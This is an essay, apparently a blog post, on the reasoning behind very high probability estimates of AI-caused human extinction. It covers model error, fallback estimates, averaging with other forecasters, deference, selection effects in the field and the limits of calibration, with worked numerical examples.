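A forecaster whose fallback estimate is 80 percent can think the model is almost as likely to be wrong as right and still put extinction at 90 percent. If the fallback is 30 percent, reaching 90 percent requires about 87 percent confidence in the model. A more convincing story about how AI kills everyone would barely lower that requirement, because the forecaster would still need 86 percent confidence in a model that put extinction at 100 percent.

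People who are equally unsure of the same model can reach very different estimates because they assign different probabilities to extinction if the model is wrong. When a critic says "you might be wrong" and a forecaster replies "yes, but we would probably die anyway", they disagree about that probability.

Eighty-seven percent is a lot of trust to place in one argument about superintelligence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower limit on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. If arguments about superintelligence were as reliable as biomedical papers, 87 percent would be easy to justify. But biomedical researchers can repeat each other's experiments, and nobody has ever tested an argument about superintelligence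 in this way.

Forecasters can protect themselves against a flawed argument by having more than one. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, they first argued that any such black hole would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they argued that black holes that didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose their electric charge either. In case that was wrong too, they showed that if such black holes were dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

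Suppose a forecaster has two arguments for doom, trusts each at 70 percent, and would put extinction at 99 percent if either one is sound. If they fail independently, both fail only 9 percent of the time, and with a fallback of 30 percent the estimate is

0.99 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.09 ≈ 0.93

If both arguments depend on the same doubtful assumption and fail together, the estimate is only 78 percent.

### Are most surprises bad?

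In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco describes how a forecaster might lower an estimate from 99 percent to 90. He says the numbers aren't his own, though his reasoning is similar.

The forecaster imagines many ways AGI development might go, and nearly all of them end in extinction. The exceptions seem fanciful, such as a sudden treaty that stops large training runs. The forecaster's model therefore puts the probability of extinction at 99 percent. The forecaster is nearly certain that the model is wrong somewhere, but thinks that "almost all surprises are bad", since most would upset the plans for controlling AGI.

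But some surprises would help. Governments might regulate AI enough to delay AGI by about ten years. Researchers might get much better at finding out what happens inside AI systems, and use this to demonstrate misalignment convincingly. More scientists might then take the danger seriously and work on it. Langosco thinks this combination is unlikely, but there are many similar scenarios, and he gives them a combined probability of 10 percent. He admits the right correction could be larger or smaller.

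Because the forecaster considers the model almost certainly wrong, the estimate depends almost entirely on the fallback. With trust of 10 percent, the fallback would have to be

(0.9 − 0.99 × 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.89

or 89 percent, to give a total of 90. The detailed scenarios hardly affect this total. What matters is the claim that people would probably die even if things went differently from how the forecaster imagines.

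Yudkowsky has defended a similar claim by comparing AI to a new rocket. An engineer building one for the first time will certainly be wrong about something, but it would be astonishing if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. This is a good reason for engineers to worry about their own plans, but Yudkowsky is predicting that the rocket will fail. If someone gives ten reasons to expect failure and one turns out to be wrong, the rocket's chances should normally go up. For example, they might have noticed that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but not thought of heat-resistant tiles.

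An error in a company's safety plan is usually bad news, but an error in the argument that every safety plan will fail is usually good news. A forecaster who says that surprises are bad is thinking of errors in safety plans, while a critic who wants more room for error is thinking of errors in the argument for doom.

The fallback can be a weighted average over both kinds of surprise. Suppose extinction is 95 percent likely after a surprise that upsets safety plans and 20 percent likely after one that undermines the argument for doom. If the two are equally common, the fallback is 57.5 percent, and a forecaster with 80 percent confidence in a model that puts extinction at 99 percent gets an overall estimate of just under 91 percent. If only a quarter of surprises upset safety plans, the fallback is about 39 percent and the overall estimate drops to about 87 percent.

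How far the estimate should fall also depends on where the forecaster started. Someone who went from 0.1 percent to 99 percent because of a single argument should go most of the way back if that argument turns out to be wrong. A fallback of 89 percent makes sense only if most of the reasons for worrying would still hold without it.

A critic should also avoid subtracting the same doubt twice. Langosco believes that people who publish high estimates have generally already lowered them to allow for model error, and Soares counts the chance that his model is badly wrong as part of his remaining probability. If a forecaster's 95 percent already includes this correction, multiplying it by 80 percent trust in the model would be a mistake. It is better to ask for the estimate before the correction, the forecaster's trust in the model, and the estimate they would fall back on if the model were wrong,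 so that people can discuss each separately.

### Meeting in the middle

A forecaster also has reason to doubt the model when other informed people disagree. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) considers two equally intelligent and well-informed people who start from the same basic assumptions. One thinks a statement is 80 percent likely to be true, and the other thinks it is 20 percent likely. At least one of them has missed something, and neither has reason to think it was the other person. If they have no time to settle the dispute, they should both move to 50 percent. The post adds that the idea of meeting such an exact equal is rather far-fetched.

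Averaging affects extreme estimates most. Bentham's Bulldog points this out about low ones. Take someone at 1 percent who decides that there is a 90 percent chance that 1 percent is right, a 2 percent chance that 30 percent is right, and an 8 percent chance that zero is right. The new estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 1.5%

so the estimate rises by half, even though the person thinks zero is four times as likely to be right as 30 percent. There is much more room above 1 percent than below it.

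Doubt about one's own model can also lower a very high estimate. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 99 percent chance of extinction, but gives that figure only a 90 percent chance of being right, with a 2 percent chance that the right figure is 70 percent and an 8 percent chance that it is 100 percent. Averaging these lowers the estimate to 98.5 percent, which raises the probability left for everything except extinction by half, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

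More serious disagreement lowers the estimate further. The median AI researcher in the latest survey gave 10 percent. A forecaster at 99 percent who averages that figure with their own falls below 90 percent if they give it more than about a tenth of the weight. For a forecaster at 95 percent, the limit is about 6 percent of the weight. So anyone who averages this way and stays above 90 percent must think the typical AI researcher's opinion deserves very little weight compared with their own.

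But there is more than one way to average. Some people who combine forecasts average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking a root. The odds are 99 to 1 for the forecaster at 99 percent and 1 to 9 for the researcher at 10 percent. With equal weights, the two methods give

ordinary average: (0.99 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.545

average of odds: √(99 × 1/9) ≈ 3.3 to 1, or about 77 percent

Under the second method, the forecaster can give the researcher's estimate as much as 35 percent of the weight and still end up at 90 percent. The ordinary average makes sense if either the forecaster or the researcher has the right probability and we can't tell which. If both are partly wrong, it isn't obvious which method is better.

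Both methods also require us to choose whose opinions to count. Bentham's Bulldog lists several people he respects whose estimates are higher than his: Toby Ord at about 10 percent, Carl Shulman at 20, and Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander at a third. If he took an ordinary average with these four, his 2.6 percent would become about 20. A forecaster at 95 percent who did the same would come down to about 38. These estimates don't all refer to exactly the same event, so the averages are only illustrative. Averaging with these four would bring the two estimates much closer together, but the forecaster at 95 percent would barely change their estimate if they chose the leaders of MIRI instead.

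### Reasons for not deferring

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't raise his estimate to 20 percent, because he thinks that deferring to people with high estimates would have worked badly for other existential risks. He also says that these people have unusual opinions on several separate questions. But he wouldn't call an estimate near 30 percent crazy.

Forecasters at the other end have similar reasons for not moving to the middle. They may think most people who disagree with them aren't their equals on this question. A researcher who builds image generators may know a great deal about AI but have spent very little time thinking about extinction. Langosco thinks 90 percent makes sense for people who have struggled with the alignment problem and found no weak spot, though not necessarily for anyone else.

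Deference can also mislead other people. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with three people whose own estimates are 80, 40 and 40 percent. If one of the two at 40 moves halfway towards 80 and reports 60, anyone who averages the three reported numbers gets 60 instead of 53, because they count part of the highest estimate twice.

The participants therefore recommend giving two numbers. An impression is what a person concludes from their own view of the evidence, and a belief is what they conclude after also considering what other people think. Someone could have an impression of 95 percent and a belief of 60. The impression is more useful for combining opinions, and the belief is better for making decisions. One participant says people at MIRI often make a similar distinction, and Soares does so a lot. Most published values of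 P(doom) aren't labeled as one or the other, so a forecaster at 95 percent and one at 60 may agree about the evidence.

Another participant simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one person at a time, with each person combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more people deferred to that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. But individuals guessed most accurately when the average counted for about 78 percent of their guess. These results are unpublished and depend on the details of the simulation. They support publishing one's own impression even when it is above 90 percent, but not necessarily adopting it as one's belief.

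Yudkowsky has a more ambitious reason for not deferring. He thinks whole fields sometimes get things badly wrong because nobody in them has much to gain from being right, and that a careful outsider can recognise such cases. A critic in the same discussion replies that this reason holds only if both claims are true, and that the best evidence for them would be a good record of picking these cases. The critic credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, about AI, but thinks the rest of its record is poor. Others in the discussion think the record is very good.

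In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's record is mixed and shows overconfidence, so people shouldn't give his estimate special weight. He worries most about newcomers, who may defer to a famous person without knowing how many others disagree. He calls his own examples cherry-picked and mostly leaves the arguments about AI aside. Failed predictions are also easier to find for someone who makes many bold ones than for a cautious person, who may have no record at all.

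### Who makes the arguments?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is uneasy about estimates as high as 80 percent, partly because he distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. Words such as "goal", "agent" and "intelligence" can change their meaning slightly from one step to the next, so that every step looks right but the conclusion doesn't follow. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 3 percent chance of containing such a slip, the whole argument is sound with a probability of

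0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

If the estimate would be 30 percent should the model be wrong, a model that gives 99 percent then supports an overall estimate of only about 81 percent. The usual reply is that extinction doesn't depend on a single chain of steps, and a weak step in one argument may not affect the others.

Sempere also thinks a selection effect shapes which arguments we hear. People who worry about AI have spent many years looking for reasons to worry and explaining them to others, while hardly anyone has spent years looking for reasons not to. If ten people search for arguments on one side and one person searches on the other, we should expect to hear more and better arguments from the ten, even if the truth is in the middle.

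A similar effect influences who joins the field. Imagine that 1,000 people read the case for doom and it convinces 100 of them. Half of those 100 start working on AI safety, and so do 9 of the 900 who weren't convinced. The field then has 59 people, and 50 of them, or about 85 percent, believe the argument. A visitor might be impressed that most of the specialists agree, even though the argument didn't convince nine in ten of the people who read it.

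This selection makes a count of the specialists less informative, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. They may have joined the field because they understood the argument better than other readers did. Selection also happens among people who build AI, since someone who expected the work to kill everyone would be less likely to take or keep the job. Low estimates from AI companies are therefore less informative too.

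### What 90 percent means

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. A well-calibrated person who makes twenty predictions at 90 percent should expect to be wrong about two of them. Langosco therefore doesn't think 90 percent is especially confident, and he says a well-calibrated person regularly changes their mind about claims at this level.

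This answers critics who hear 90 percent as a claim of certainty, but it doesn't show that 90 percent is the right probability of extinction. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days given a 90 percent chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, so we can't check a forecast of it this way.

Suppose one forecaster gives 90 percent to extinction by 2100 and another gives 10 percent. If people are still alive in 2101, that favours the lower estimate by 9 to 1, but it does not rule out the higher one, under which survival still had a 10 percent chance. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to count that as evidence for the higher estimate.

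We can check the same person's forecasts on other subjects, but we need many of them. Someone whose 90 percent predictions come true only 80 percent of the time still has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. Good calibration on elections or share prices may not carry over to superintelligence. Forecasts about AI over the next year or two are more relevant, but they often share a few assumptions. A person who expects rapid progress could correctly predict twenty benchmark results and still know little about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.
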